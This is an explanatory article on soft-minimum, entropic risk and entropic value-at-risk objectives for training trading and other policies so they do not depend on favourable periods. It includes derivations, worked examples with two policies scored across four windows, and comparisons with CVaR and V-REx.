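# Soft-minimum and entropic risk objectives for training policies against their worst periods

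## How a policy trained on average performance comes to depend on good periods

During training, a soft-minimum objective scores a decision rule separately on each stretch of the data and gives the worst stretches the most weight. Entropic risk, a measure from mathematical finance, applies the same formula to losses instead of gains. Training usually scores a rule once, on its average result over all the data, but a rule can have a good average because of a few easy stretches and fail in the rest. Researchers have therefore tried soft-minimum and entropic objectives on trading systems, classifiers, robot controllers and language models. The problem is easiest to see in trading, because a market's history is one long record with obvious good and bad years.

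### Learning a rule from its own results

A policy is a learned rule that maps what a system observes to an action. A robot's policy might turn joint angles into a motor command. In *End-to-End Parametric Portfolio Policies for Cross-Asset Futures Timing* (Pollok and Robik, 2026), the policy is a neural network that turns recent returns on sixteen futures contracts into a portfolio share for each.

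The older way to build a trading policy is to forecast prices, then decide how much to bet on the forecast. End-to-end training merges these two steps. Lim, Zohren and Roberts (2019), in *Enhancing Time Series Momentum Strategies Using Deep Neural Networks*, had a network output the position itself, a number between −1 (the largest bet on a fall) and +1 (the largest bet on a rise). Because nobody knows what the correct position was on each past day, they trained the network on its results instead. The training procedure multiplies each position by the return that followed, which gives the return the policy would have earned, and computes one score from the whole series. It then calculates how a slight change in each of the network's parameters would affect the score, moves them all in the direction that raises it, and repeats. On 88 futures contracts, a network trained this way more than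 doubled the performance of traditional trend-following rules before trading costs. It stayed ahead with costs of up to two or three hundredths of a per cent.

Training a policy on its trading results avoids a mismatch between forecast accuracy and profit. *Tabular Deep Learning for Algorithmic Trading* (2026) points out that a model can forecast most days correctly and still trade badly because it is wrong on the few days with the biggest moves. Trend followers, by contrast, can lose on most of their trades and still make money. But a policy trained on results learns whatever behavior its score rewards.

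Most scores reward an average. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains policies by trial and error, the standard aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it. In trading the usual score is the Sharpe ratio, the mean return divided by the standard deviation of return:

Sharpe ratio = √252 × (mean daily return ÷ standard deviation of daily returns)

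The standard deviation measures how much returns vary from day to day, and the factor √252 converts the daily ratio to a yearly one, because a year has about 252 trading days. A policy that makes 0.05% a day on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8%, has a Sharpe ratio of about 1.0. Doubling every position doubles both the average return and the standard deviation, so increasing all positions proportionally doesn't change the Sharpe ratio.

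A pooled objective computes a score such as the Sharpe ratio once, over the whole history, so the order of the days doesn't affect it. A policy that earns steadily for ten years and one that earns everything in three of those years can have the same pooled Sharpe ratio.

### Regimes and windows

A regime is a condition that lasts for a while, such as a calm market or a slippery floor. Markets go through many regimes. Pollok and Robik tracked the one-year Sharpe ratio of an equal-weighted holding in each of six asset classes from 2001 to 2024, and the ratio changed sign repeatedly in every class.

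Some data are labeled by regime, but market data usually aren't. One response is to infer the regime with a statistical model and switch trading models to match. *Tabular Deep Learning for Algorithmic Trading* cautions that misidentifying the current regime means using the wrong model, and that tuning a separate model for each regime adds more chances to overfit to past conditions that may never return.

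Windows are cruder but need no detection. A window is one block of training history on which the trainer scores the policy separately. *DeePM* (Wood, Roberts and Zohren, 2026) uses blocks of 63 trading days, about a quarter of a year. Outside finance, a window can be one environment or one group of examples. Windows need not line up with regimes, since a quarter can contain both a crash and the recovery. They can also expose a weakness only if the training history includes conditions that bring it out. For example, *CLQT* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents that manage portfolios, tested agents while the main US share index rose 27% and never fell more than 8.9% from a peak. The agents with the best raw returns had taken the most risk, and caution reduced returns. Dividing that record into windows would not have shown how the agents perform in a bad market.

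### Two policies and four windows

Suppose a trader must choose between two policies and knows the true Sharpe ratio of each, with no sampling error, in four windows of equal length.

| | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Policy B | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Training on the mean picks A, and training on the minimum picks B. A scores one point lower than B in window 4 but 1.8 points higher across the other three windows combined. The mean weights all four windows equally, so A's mean is 0.2 points higher. More training will not fix window 4, because this objective rewards losing money there in exchange for larger gains elsewhere.

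Whether A is the wrong choice depends on how often conditions like those in window 4 recur. They make up a quarter of this history. If they make up more than 37.5% of the future, with the other three sharing the rest equally, B has the higher average. A trader who trains on the mean is assuming that the mix of conditions will stay roughly as it was.

The pooled Sharpe ratio is close to the mean of the window scores only when the policy's returns are about equally volatile in every window. If A's volatility is 10% a year in every window, its pooled score is 1.0. If its volatility in window 4 is 20% instead, the loss there doubles and the pooled score drops to about 0.66, below B's 0.8. If its volatility in that window is 5%, the pooled score rises to about 1.18. Pooling therefore already penalises losses in turbulent windows to some extent, but it penalises losses in quiet ones less. Wood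 and colleagues favour pooling over a plain average of window Sharpe ratios because a ratio estimated from a short window is noisy and biased. They also warn that a pooled score can be high even when the losses are concentrated in a few windows.

Real strategies also show wide gaps between their overall score and their worst stretch. In *Measuring Strategy-Decay Risk*, Alexander and Fabozzi (2026) took thirteen well-known stock-picking strategies, with data starting in 1980, and split each one's history at the date that made the Sharpe ratio on one side as low as possible, with each side lasting at least two years. A strategy based on companies' debt issuance had the highest overall Sharpe ratio, 1.14, but its ratio was 1.38 up to December 2016 and −0.05 afterwards. Quality, with an overall ratio of only 0.65, was the only strategy whose worse side stayed above zero, at 0.06.

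Searching for the worst date exaggerates these gaps. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio over two years is about 0.7, so even a strategy whose underlying performance never changed would have a bad period somewhere by chance. The bad period for debt issuance lasted about seven years, so chance is a less convincing explanation there.

### Three problems under one name

Practitioners often say that a policy like A has overfitted to favourable regimes. This can refer to three different problems, and a worst-case objective does not affect all three in the same way.

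One way a policy comes to depend on good periods is by fitting noise. A flexible network can memorise accidents in its training data, including the lucky days of a good year. When Pollok and Robik trained for too long, the score kept rising on the training data and a gap opened between it and the score on held-back data. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) followed 97 published predictors of share returns and found that portfolios built on them earned 26% less outside the period that the original researchers had studied. They treat that figure as an upper bound on the effect of data mining.

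A policy can also learn a pattern that is real but holds only some of the time. McLean and Pontiff found that returns on the same predictors were 58% lower after publication, and they attribute 32 percentage points of that drop to investors who read the research and weakened real patterns by trading on them. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, studied 1,726 strategies that banks and asset managers had marketed on simulated past results. Volatility-adjusted returns fell by 2.1 to 3.1 percentage points once the strategies went live. Among strategies of the same type, the simulated record had almost no predictive value. Most of that record reflected good conditions for the whole type before launch, and the strategies launched in the most favorable conditions deteriorated most.

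A trained policy can learn a simple pattern that works only part of the time. Pollok and Robik note that in markets that drift upwards, a network can raise its Sharpe ratio just by holding a steady share of the market. Their better network seems to have done mostly this in equities, where its return beyond market exposure was small and statistically insignificant.

Even specialists struggle to tell noise from a pattern that holds only part of the time. *Pockets of Predictability* (Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann, 2023) reported that US share returns are predictable in short bursts separated by long stretches with no predictability. *Pockets of Predictability: A Replication* traced this result to an error in the code that let future data leak into the forecasts, and most of the conclusions failed once the error was corrected. The three researchers have not conceded, and their *Reply to Replication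 Study* still links the pockets to a model in which investors' expectations adjust slowly.

The remaining problem, shown in the table, is that a policy can accept losses in rare periods because gains in other periods offset them in the average. This involves no statistical mistake. The classic case is momentum trading, which buys shares that have recently done well and bets against those that have done badly. *Momentum Crashes* (Daniel and Moskowitz, 2014) gives it a Sharpe ratio of 0.60 in US shares from 1927 to 2013, against 0.41 for the market. But in July and August 1932, the shares it was betting against rose 232%, while the shares it held rose 32%. *Tail Risk in Momentum Strategy Returns* (Daniel, Jagannathan and Kim, 2012) counted losses of more than 20% in only 13 of 978 months. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) argues that, for a given expected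 return, selecting for a high Sharpe ratio favours regular modest profits with an occasional crash.

Momentum's crashes turn out not to be necessary for its profits. Fourteen of its fifteen worst months came after the market had fallen over the previous two years, so the danger is partly forecastable. The original rule was too rigid to adapt, but Daniel and Moskowitz built a version that scales its bets using forecasts of momentum's return and volatility, and it roughly doubled the Sharpe ratio. They designed it to maximise the Sharpe ratio over the whole period, which is a pooled objective. A bad window therefore does not by itself prove that the average is the wrong thing to train on. A worst-case objective adds something when there is a real trade-off between average and worst-period performance, as there is between A and B, or when pooled training fails in practice to find the better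 policy.

Where the trade-off is real, if a policy is scored by its minimum across windows, a gain in window 1 cannot make up for a loss in window 4, so A is no longer the best choice. This follows from arithmetic, at least for the training history.

Worst-case training could either increase or reduce overfitting to noise. Putting less weight on good windows reduces the reward for memorising their lucky days, but it shifts the weight to a handful of bad windows, whose chance events a network can memorise just as well. The effect on part-time patterns depends largely on whether the history includes a stretch in which the pattern failed. If it does, relying on the pattern gives the policy a low window score, and training pushes it towards a more robust strategy, if there is one to learn. If the pattern fades only after the data end, no weighting of past windows will reveal the change. In eleven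 of Alexander and Fabozzi's thirteen strategies, the weaker side of the cut was the later one, which looks more like fading than like a bad regime that comes and goes. Only results on new data can show whether worst-case training helps with either problem.

### The average, the minimum or something between

Training on average performance uses every window and suits someone who expects the future to resemble the past and can endure bad periods. It would be a poor choice for a fund whose investors leave after one bad year, or for a robot that breaks when it falls.

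Training on the minimum protects the worst window but can sacrifice too much in the others. Under this objective, a third policy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.6 in every window would beat B, although it gains only 0.1 in window 4 and loses 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 in the others. The minimum is also very sensitive to luck when the scores are estimates. Over 63 trading days, the standard error of an annualised Sharpe ratio is about 2. If a policy had a true Sharpe ratio of 1.0 in each of four such windows, its lowest estimate would average roughly −1 by chance alone.

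The soft-minimum is a compromise between the minimum and the mean. It counts every window but gives the bad ones more weight, and a single parameter sets how close it is to either extreme. DeePM adds it to a pooled Sharpe ratio and trains the policy on both.

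## The soft-minimum and the reweighting it implies

The soft-minimum turns a policy's window scores into a single number. To compute it, divide each score by the temperature τ (tau), a positive number that the trainer chooses, then reverse the sign and take the exponential. Average the results over the windows, take the natural logarithm and multiply by −τ. For n windows with scores p₁ to pₙ:

soft-minimum = −τ ln[(1/n) Σ exp(−pᵢ/τ)]

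The exponential gives lower scores more influence. If one window scores τ points lower than another, its term in the sum is e (about 2.7) times as large. The logarithm converts the average back into the units of the scores, so a policy that scores 0.8 in every window has a soft-minimum of 0.8 at any temperature. In DeePM, Wood and colleagues apply the formula to the windows' Sharpe ratios.

The table below shows the calculation for policies A and B at τ = 1. Its weights come from the soft-minimum's gradient, which the next part derives.

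| | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: score | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| A: exp(−score) | 0.135 | 0.223 | 0.368 | 1.649 |
| A: weight | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| B: score | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B: exp(−score) | 0.368 | 0.407 | 0.449 | 0.607 |
| B: weight | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

A's exponentials average 0.594, and minus the logarithm of 0.594 is 0.52. B's average 0.458, which gives 0.78. B therefore scores higher even though A has the higher mean. Above a temperature of about 2.3, A scores higher.

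At very low temperatures the soft-minimum becomes the ordinary minimum. To see why, let m be the lowest score. The sum of exponentials is at least exp(−m/τ), because it includes that term, and at most n times exp(−m/τ), because no term is larger. Dividing by n, taking logarithms and multiplying by −τ, which reverses the inequalities, gives

m ≤ soft-minimum ≤ m + τ ln n

As τ approaches zero, τ ln n does too, so the soft-minimum converges to the minimum, m. For policy A at τ = 0.1, the soft-minimum is −0.36 and the minimum is −0.5.

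At high temperatures, the soft-minimum approaches the mean score p̄. Every pᵢ/τ is then close to zero, where exp(−x) is nearly 1 − x, so the average of the exponentials is nearly 1 − p̄/τ. Since ln(1 − x) is nearly −x for small x, multiplying the logarithm by −τ gives approximately p̄, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/τ. The soft-minimum never exceeds the mean, because the average of exponentials is at least as large as the exponential of the average exponent (Jensen's inequality).

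Entropic risk uses losses, which are the scores with the sign reversed:

entropic risk = τ ln[(1/n) Σ exp(lossᵢ/τ)]

This is exactly minus the soft-minimum, so minimising entropic risk and maximising the soft-minimum produce the same policy.

### The gradient and its weights

To train a policy on the soft-minimum, the trainer needs to know how it responds to a change in each window's score. The derivative of −τ ln x is −τ/x, where x is the average of the exponentials, and the derivative of that average with respect to pᵢ is −exp(−pᵢ/τ)/(nτ). When the two are multiplied together, n and τ cancel:

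∂(soft-minimum)/∂pᵢ = exp(−pᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(−pⱼ/τ) = qᵢ

These qᵢ are the adversarial weights, which are all positive and sum to one. For policy A at τ = 1, raising the score in window 4 by 0.01 raises the soft-minimum by about 0.007, twelve times as much as the same improvement in window 1. The weights depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding half a point to every window leaves them unchanged.

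Each score depends on the policy's parameters, so by the chain rule the gradient of the soft-minimum with respect to those parameters is

∇(soft-minimum) = Σ qᵢ ∇pᵢ

*Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2020) derives the equivalent formula for losses on individual training examples. An ordinary weighted mean, Σ wᵢpᵢ, with constant weights wᵢ has the gradient Σ wᵢ∇pᵢ. If those constants equal the current adversarial weights, this gradient is identical to the soft-minimum's, and so is the resulting training step.

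The step changes the scores, so the weights must be recomputed. Suppose training raises policy A's score in window 4 from −0.5 to 0.5 and leaves its other scores unchanged. The weight on window 4 drops from 0.69 to 0.46, and the weight on window 3 rises from 0.15 to 0.28. With the old weights, training would continue to favour window 4 as heavily as when the policy was losing money there.

Constant weights are also unreliable for choosing between policies that differ a lot. With the weights produced by A's scores, the weighted mean is 0.06 for A and 0.61 for B. With the weights produced by B's scores, it is 0.81 for A and 0.76 for B, so each policy looks worse than the other under its own weights. The two gradients match only at the current policy, so constant weights can show which small change to make next but cannot rank distant alternatives.

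The weighted mean Σ qᵢpᵢ has the right gradient only if the program treats the weights as constants. If the program also differentiates the weights, which is an easy mistake to make, the coefficient on window i becomes qᵢ[1 − (pᵢ − p̄)/τ], where p̄ is the weighted mean. For window 1, policy A's best, this coefficient is about −0.05, so training would push the policy to do worse in that window.

### The dual form

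The same weights also solve a minimisation problem. Imagine an adversary who can put any weights on the windows, as long as they are not negative and sum to one, and who wants the policy's weighted mean score to be as low as possible. Uneven weights cost the adversary τ for every unit of KL divergence, which measures how far the weights are from equal. The unit is the nat, and the formula is

KL = Σ qᵢ ln(nqᵢ)

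Equal weights have a divergence of zero. Putting all the weight on one window has a divergence of ln n, or 1.39 nats for four windows. The lowest total the adversary can reach is the soft-minimum:

soft-minimum = minimum over q of [Σ qᵢpᵢ + τ Σ qᵢ ln(nqᵢ)]

This is the Gibbs variational principle. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2023) identify it in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* as a special case of the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which covers probability distributions in general. Wood and colleagues use a Lagrangian, a standard tool for minimising something under a constraint, to prove it for windows. The version below replaces their losses with scores.

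The constraint is that the weights sum to one. Add it to the objective with a multiplier η (eta):

L = Σ qᵢpᵢ + τ Σ qᵢ ln(nqᵢ) + η(Σ qᵢ − 1)

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero:

pᵢ + τ[ln(nqᵢ) + 1] + η = 0

Solving for qᵢ gives

qᵢ = (1/n) exp(−1 − η/τ) × exp(−pᵢ/τ)

Everything before the multiplication sign is the same for every window, so qᵢ is proportional to exp(−pᵢ/τ). Since the weights must sum to one, they are exactly the adversarial weights from the gradient. Exponentials are positive, so the weights also satisfy the nonnegativity constraint. The objective is strictly convex in the weights, so this minimum is unique.

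The value at that minimum is the soft-minimum, S. From the definitions of S and qᵢ, ln(nqᵢ) equals (S − pᵢ)/τ, so the penalty term τ Σ qᵢ ln(nqᵢ) equals S − Σ qᵢpᵢ. Adding the weighted mean Σ qᵢpᵢ gives S.

The numbers for policy A at τ = 1 agree. Its weighted mean is 0.06 and the divergence of its weights is 0.46 nats, which add up to 0.52. For B the weighted mean is 0.76 and the divergence only 0.02, for a total of 0.78. Other weights do worse from the adversary's point of view. Against policy A:

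| Weights on windows 1 to 4 | Weighted mean | KL divergence | Total at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| One sixth each on 1 to 3, half on 4 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Adversarial weights | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Everything on 4 | −0.50 | 1.39 | 0.89 |

The dual form also shows that the soft-minimum never falls as the temperature rises. A higher τ increases the penalty on every uneven set of weights and leaves the penalty on equal weights at zero, so the lowest total the adversary can reach cannot fall. The dual form also explains the programming mistake. When a program differentiates the weighted mean and the penalty together, the terms that come from the changing weights cancel. If the program drops the penalty but still differentiates the weights, the terms from the weighted mean remain uncancelled.

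### In what sense there is an adversary

Maximising the soft-minimum over policies is equivalent to playing a game in which the trainer picks a policy, and an opponent looks at its window scores and picks the most damaging weights, taking into account a penalty on those weights. In many such games the opponent is a second network that has to be trained. Here the opponent's best reply has a closed form, so the training code contains no adversary and computes only scores, exponentials and a gradient.

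The game is one of several accurate descriptions of the objective. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, study a decision maker who doubts their model of the world. They show that three ways of expressing the doubt lead to the same outcomes: making the decision maker more averse to risk, making their beliefs more pessimistic, or adding a malevolent second player. For windows, the weights play the role of the pessimistic beliefs. When training stops at a policy where the soft-minimum's gradient is zero, the gradient of the weighted mean with the final weights is also zero. A trainer who believed that the future would mix the windows in those proportions, and trained on the plain weighted mean, would find no small change worth making to that policy.

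The game shows that the training guards against a future made of the same windows in different proportions. The adversary cannot add new conditions or change what happened inside a window, and it cannot remove a window entirely, since every weight stays above zero. Wood and colleagues suggest reading the weights as a diagnostic: if a few windows hold most of the weight, those are the stress scenarios that currently drive training.

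Hansen and Sargent (2023), in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, distinguish uncertainty about how likely each of several models is from the suspicion that each model is itself wrong. A soft-minimum over windows addresses the first kind of doubt, here about the mix of windows. It uses each window's score without correcting for luck.

### High temperatures and the variance of the scores

When τ is large compared with the differences between scores, the soft-minimum is close to a simpler formula. Let μ be the mean score and v the variance across windows, meaning the average squared distance from the mean. Expand each exponential to second order:

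exp(−pᵢ/τ) ≈ 1 − pᵢ/τ + pᵢ²/(2τ²)

The average of the squared scores is v + μ², so the average of these terms is 1 − μ/τ + (v + μ²)/(2τ²). Now take the logarithm, using ln(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2. The two terms in μ² cancel and leave −μ/τ + v/(2τ²). Multiplying by −τ gives

soft-minimum ≈ μ − v/(2τ)

Policy A has a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.875. At τ = 5 the approximation gives 0.9125, close to the exact value of 0.909. The approximation fails badly at low temperatures. At τ = 0.25 it gives −0.75, while the exact value is −0.15. A soft-minimum can't be as low as −0.75 here, because that is below A's worst window.

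Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017) show in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* that any smooth measure of divergence, not just KL, leads to the same variance term, up to a constant factor. The choice of measure affects later terms of the expansion, which involve the scores' skewness (lopsidedness) and kurtosis (tail weight). For the soft-minimum, the skewness term lowers the value when the scores have a long lower tail, as policy A's do.

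The expansion also explains why a little robustness can take little away from average performance. Near the policy with the highest mean, a small change to the policy barely affects the mean but can noticeably reduce the variance, which is generally not flat there. Gotoh and colleagues tested this by reweighting single data points rather than windows. In a portfolio of ten assets with 50 months of data, a setting equivalent to τ = 1/3 cut the variance of the investor's utility on resampled data by 42% and lowered its average by 0.07%. Their theory assumes that the reward is concave, with a single peak, and a neural network's training score is not. The theory also does not cover low temperatures, where their experiments showed average performance falling faster and faster.

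*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020) also uses a variance penalty, but to train image classifiers that keep working when conditions change. Its method, V-REx, divides the training data into groups and minimises the sum of the group losses plus β times their variance. Dividing this objective by the number of groups n gives the mean loss plus β/n times the variance. At high temperatures, entropic risk is approximately the mean loss plus the variance divided by 2τ. This approximation equals the scaled V-REx objective when β = n/(2τ).

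In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) objected that V-REx lacked theoretical backing and proposed a slightly different penalty with a theory behind it. The match with entropic risk partly justifies V-REx, since a mild variance penalty is nearly the same as training against a mild adversary. But V-REx users often choose strong penalties. With two groups, a β of 100 corresponds to a temperature of 0.01, and the approximation is then reliable only if the two losses differ by about 0.01 or less.

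When the penalty is strong, the variance formula and the true soft-minimum can move in opposite directions. For policy A at τ = 0.5, the variance formula gives 1.0 − 0.875 = 0.125. If the policy's Sharpe ratio in window 1 falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the formula's score rises to 0.20 because the windows have become more alike, while the true soft-minimum falls from 0.157 to 0.152. The soft-minimum's weights are all positive, so a worse result in one window can never raise it.

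Krueger and colleagues regard giving up performance in this way as an advantage, and one of their experiments shows why. They trained on two groups of coloured images of handwritten digits. In both groups, colour predicted the label better than shape did, but in the test images the link between colour and label was reversed. Training on the worst group got 22% of the test images right, hardly better than the 17% from ordinary training, because relying on colour helped in both groups and no positive weighting of them could discourage it. V-REx got 69%, but its accuracy on the training images was 17 percentage points lower than with worst-group training. On four standard benchmarks, though, V-REx did about as well as ordinary training. It also cannot distinguish a group that the classifier has learned badly from one that is noisy, so it may make predictions equally poor in every group. A trading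 policy faces the same risk, since no policy can earn much in some quarters, and equalising scores would then mean giving up profits in the good quarters.

Another argument for the worst-case form is computational. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) notes that subtracting a variance usually destroys convexity, the property that lets an optimiser reliably find the best solution. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) adds that even simple mean–variance problems can be intractable, whereas taking a worst case over reweightings keeps a convex problem convex. This matters for linear models, but a neural network's training problem is already non-convex, so for deep trading policies the stronger reason to prefer the soft-minimum is that it never rewards a worse score.

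### Where the idea came from

The soft-minimum formula was originally a way to value gambles. Economists describe a person's attitude to risk with a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, and assume that people prefer the gamble with the highest average utility. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount that a person would value equally. For the exponential utility function −exp(−x/τ), the soft-minimum formula gives the certainty equivalent, with the gamble's probabilities in place of equal weights on windows.

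*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) compares a guaranteed 50 with a 5% chance of 1,000. Both are worth 50 on average, but most people take the guaranteed amount. Someone with exponential utility and τ = 500 would value the gamble at about 22. Similarly, policy A's soft-minimum of 0.52 is the guaranteed Sharpe ratio that someone with exponential utility and τ = 1 would accept in exchange for a random draw from A's four windows.

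Under exponential utility, a person's aversion to risk, as economists usually measure it, is 1/τ at every level of wealth, so adding the same sum to every outcome never changes a choice. This is convenient when rewards accumulate over time, because what someone has already earned doesn't affect the next decision. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, applied exponential utility to systems that move at random between states and give a reward at each step. They replaced the average reward with the certainty equivalent of the reward and gave procedures for finding the best policy over limited and unlimited periods. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz credit them with starting and naming the field. Also in 1972, Kort and Bertsekas used the exponential form in optimisation as a smooth substitute for a maximum.

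In 1973 Jacobson related control problems with an exponential criterion to games between two opposing controllers. The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* use the dual form to show the same connection in Howard and Matheson's setting. At every step, an opponent distorts the probabilities of the next state and incurs a KL-divergence penalty for doing so. This opponent is more flexible than one who reweights windows, because it can change the probabilities at each step and not just how often whole periods occur.

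*Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), a survey, reports that exponential utility was still the most common way to represent risk in research on autonomous systems, but warns that it may not reflect what a particular user wants and that the alternatives tend to be more complicated. The same warning applies to windows. For example, an exponential curve has no threshold, so it doesn't reflect the situation of a fund that must close if it loses 20%.

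Hansen and Sargent brought the idea into economics in 2001 and changed its meaning. Their decision maker knows the probabilities that a model assigns but doesn't trust the model, and so judges each plan by the lowest value, over alternative models, of its expected result plus a penalty for the alternative's distance from the original. With KL divergence as the distance, this is the dual form, and the size of the penalty plays the role of τ. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) notes that these preferences approach ordinary expected utility as the penalty grows without limit, just as the soft-minimum approaches the mean. Strzalecki worked out in 2011 which principles of choice lead to these preferences, and *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) says they are used throughout macroeconomics and finance. Capping the divergence instead of penalizing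 it leads to entropic value-at-risk.

Li and colleagues noticed in 2020 that machine learning had made little use of the formula despite this history. They applied it to losses on training examples, under the name tilted empirical risk minimisation, with a tilt t equal to 1/τ. A positive tilt emphasises the largest losses, while a negative tilt plays down outliers, which helps when some training labels are wrong. For a class of models that includes linear and logistic regression, they proved that raising a positive tilt never increases the trained model's worst loss or reduces its average loss.

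Li and colleagues also tilted twice, first over the examples within each group and then over the groups. If both tilts are equal, the groups drop out of the formula, leaving only the individual examples. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* proves a similar result for a decision maker with doubts at two levels. The levels merge into a single entropic criterion only when both have the same parameter.

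The same algebra applies to trading windows of equal length. If each window's score were a soft-minimum of its daily returns, at the same temperature as the soft-minimum over windows, moving a day from one window to another would not change the objective. The division into windows affects training only because trainers score each window differently, such as by its mean return or Sharpe ratio.

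## Entropic value-at-risk and how it differs from a fixed temperature

The soft-minimum penalizes its adversary by τ for each nat of KL divergence. Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) instead limits the adversary to a fixed number of nats, with no penalty up to that limit. Ahmadi-Javid introduced EVaR in *Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2012) as a relative of two older measures of financial risk, value-at-risk (VaR) and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR).

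### Three measures of loss

All three measures depend on a confidence level α between 0 and 1, and a higher α means more caution. Here they apply to window losses, each of which is a negated Sharpe ratio, so a loss of −2 is a very good quarter.

- VaR is the smallest number that at least a share α of the losses do not exceed.
- CVaR is the average loss in the worst 1−α of the windows.
- EVaR is the highest weighted mean loss that an adversary can reach with weights whose KL divergence from equal weights is at most C = −ln(1−α).

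At α = 0.5 the KL budget C is 0.69 nats, and the two policies from the earlier example compare as follows:

| | Mean loss | VaR | CVaR | EVaR | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | −1.0 | −1.5 | −0.25 | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| Policy B | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.65 | −0.57 | −0.5 |

VaR favours A, because it takes no account of how bad the losses beyond it are. CVaR and EVaR both favour B.

### From the Chernoff bound to a KL budget

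EVaR began as an upper bound on VaR. Pick a window at random and call its loss Z. For any positive number t, Z is at least ℓ exactly when exp(tZ) is at least exp(tℓ). A positive quantity can reach a given level with a probability of at most its mean divided by that level (Markov's inequality), so

P(Z ≥ ℓ) ≤ E[exp(tZ)] × exp(−tℓ)

This is the Chernoff bound. Set the right-hand side equal to 1−α and solve for ℓ:

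ℓ = (1/t) ln E[exp(tZ)] − (1/t) ln(1−α)

At most a share 1−α of the windows have losses of ℓ or more, so VaR cannot be higher than ℓ. Every t gives a valid bound, and EVaR is the lowest of them. Writing τ for 1/t turns the first term into entropic risk:

EVaR = minimum over τ > 0 of [entropic risk at τ + τC]

*Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) gives the same derivation for returns, with the signs reversed.

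This formula gives the same value as the definition based on the adversary's budget. Suppose the adversary may exceed the budget, but its objective falls by τ for every nat of KL divergence above C and rises by τ for every nat below. Any weights within the budget then score at least as high as before, so the adversary's maximum cannot fall. That maximum is the entropic risk plus τC, so the sum is never below EVaR. At the temperature where the adversary's best weights use exactly C nats, the adjustment is zero and the sum equals EVaR. The derivative of the sum with respect to τ is C minus the KL divergence of those weights, so it is zero at this temperature. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler (2017), in *An Analytical Study of Norms and Banach Spaces*, prove the result for a broad class of probability distributions.

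### EVaR is the loosest of the three

At any given α, VaR ≤ CVaR ≤ EVaR. The second inequality holds because EVaR's adversary can choose any weights that CVaR's adversary can. CVaR's adversary can multiply a window's equal weight by at most 1/(1−α). The KL divergence is a weighted average of the logarithms of those multiples, so it cannot exceed ln[1/(1−α)], which is EVaR's budget C. *Entropy Based Risk Measures* (2018) explains that the budget is set this way to link EVaR to VaR and CVaR at the same confidence level.

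For normally distributed losses, formulas in *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk* (Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti, 2017) put the 95% VaR at 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, CVaR at 2.06 and EVaR at 2.45. The gap between CVaR and EVaR can be much wider for pass-or-fail outcomes, which Delbaen (2015) analyzes in *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"*. If a robot fails in 10% of its training environments, an adversary at α = 0.5 can raise the failure rate to 20% under CVaR and to about 58% under EVaR.

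EVaR is the tightest upper bound on VaR that the Chernoff inequality can give, but CVaR is a tighter bound. Many descriptions obscure this order by calling EVaR the "tightest" bound. Wood and colleagues wrongly introduce EVaR, straight after CVaR, as a "strictly tighter" upper bound.

The meaning of α also varies between sources. In 2017, Ahmadi-Javid used α for the confidence level in a paper with Pichler and for the share of cases in the tail in a paper with Fallah-Tafti. The survey *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) uses β for the tail share, so β close to 1 means almost no caution, while in *RASR* (2022), on planning under uncertainty, it means extreme caution. *RASR* also measures rewards instead of losses, so EVaR is the lowest of the three instead of the highest. Wood and colleagues mix conventions within a page. Their first formula for EVaR implies a budget of −ln α, and their next one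 uses −ln(1−α). At α = 0.95, the first budget is 0.05 nats, which gives hardly any protection, and the second is 3.0 nats, which gives a great deal.

### A price per nat or a fixed budget

Föllmer and Knispel's *Convex Risk Measures* compares the adversary under a fixed temperature with the adversary under EVaR. A fixed temperature keeps the penalty per nat of relative entropy constant, so the amount of relative entropy the adversary uses depends on the policy. EVaR fixes that amount instead, and the temperature adjusts.

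Policies A and B show the difference clearly because the gaps between B's scores are exactly one fifth of the gaps between A's.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed temperature, τ = 1** | | |
| KL divergence spent (nats) | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Equivalent α | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Weight on window 4 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Weighted mean score | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| **Fixed budget, C = 0.46 nats** | | |
| Temperature | 1.0 | 0.2 |
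| Weight on window 4 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Weighted mean score | 0.06 | 0.61 |

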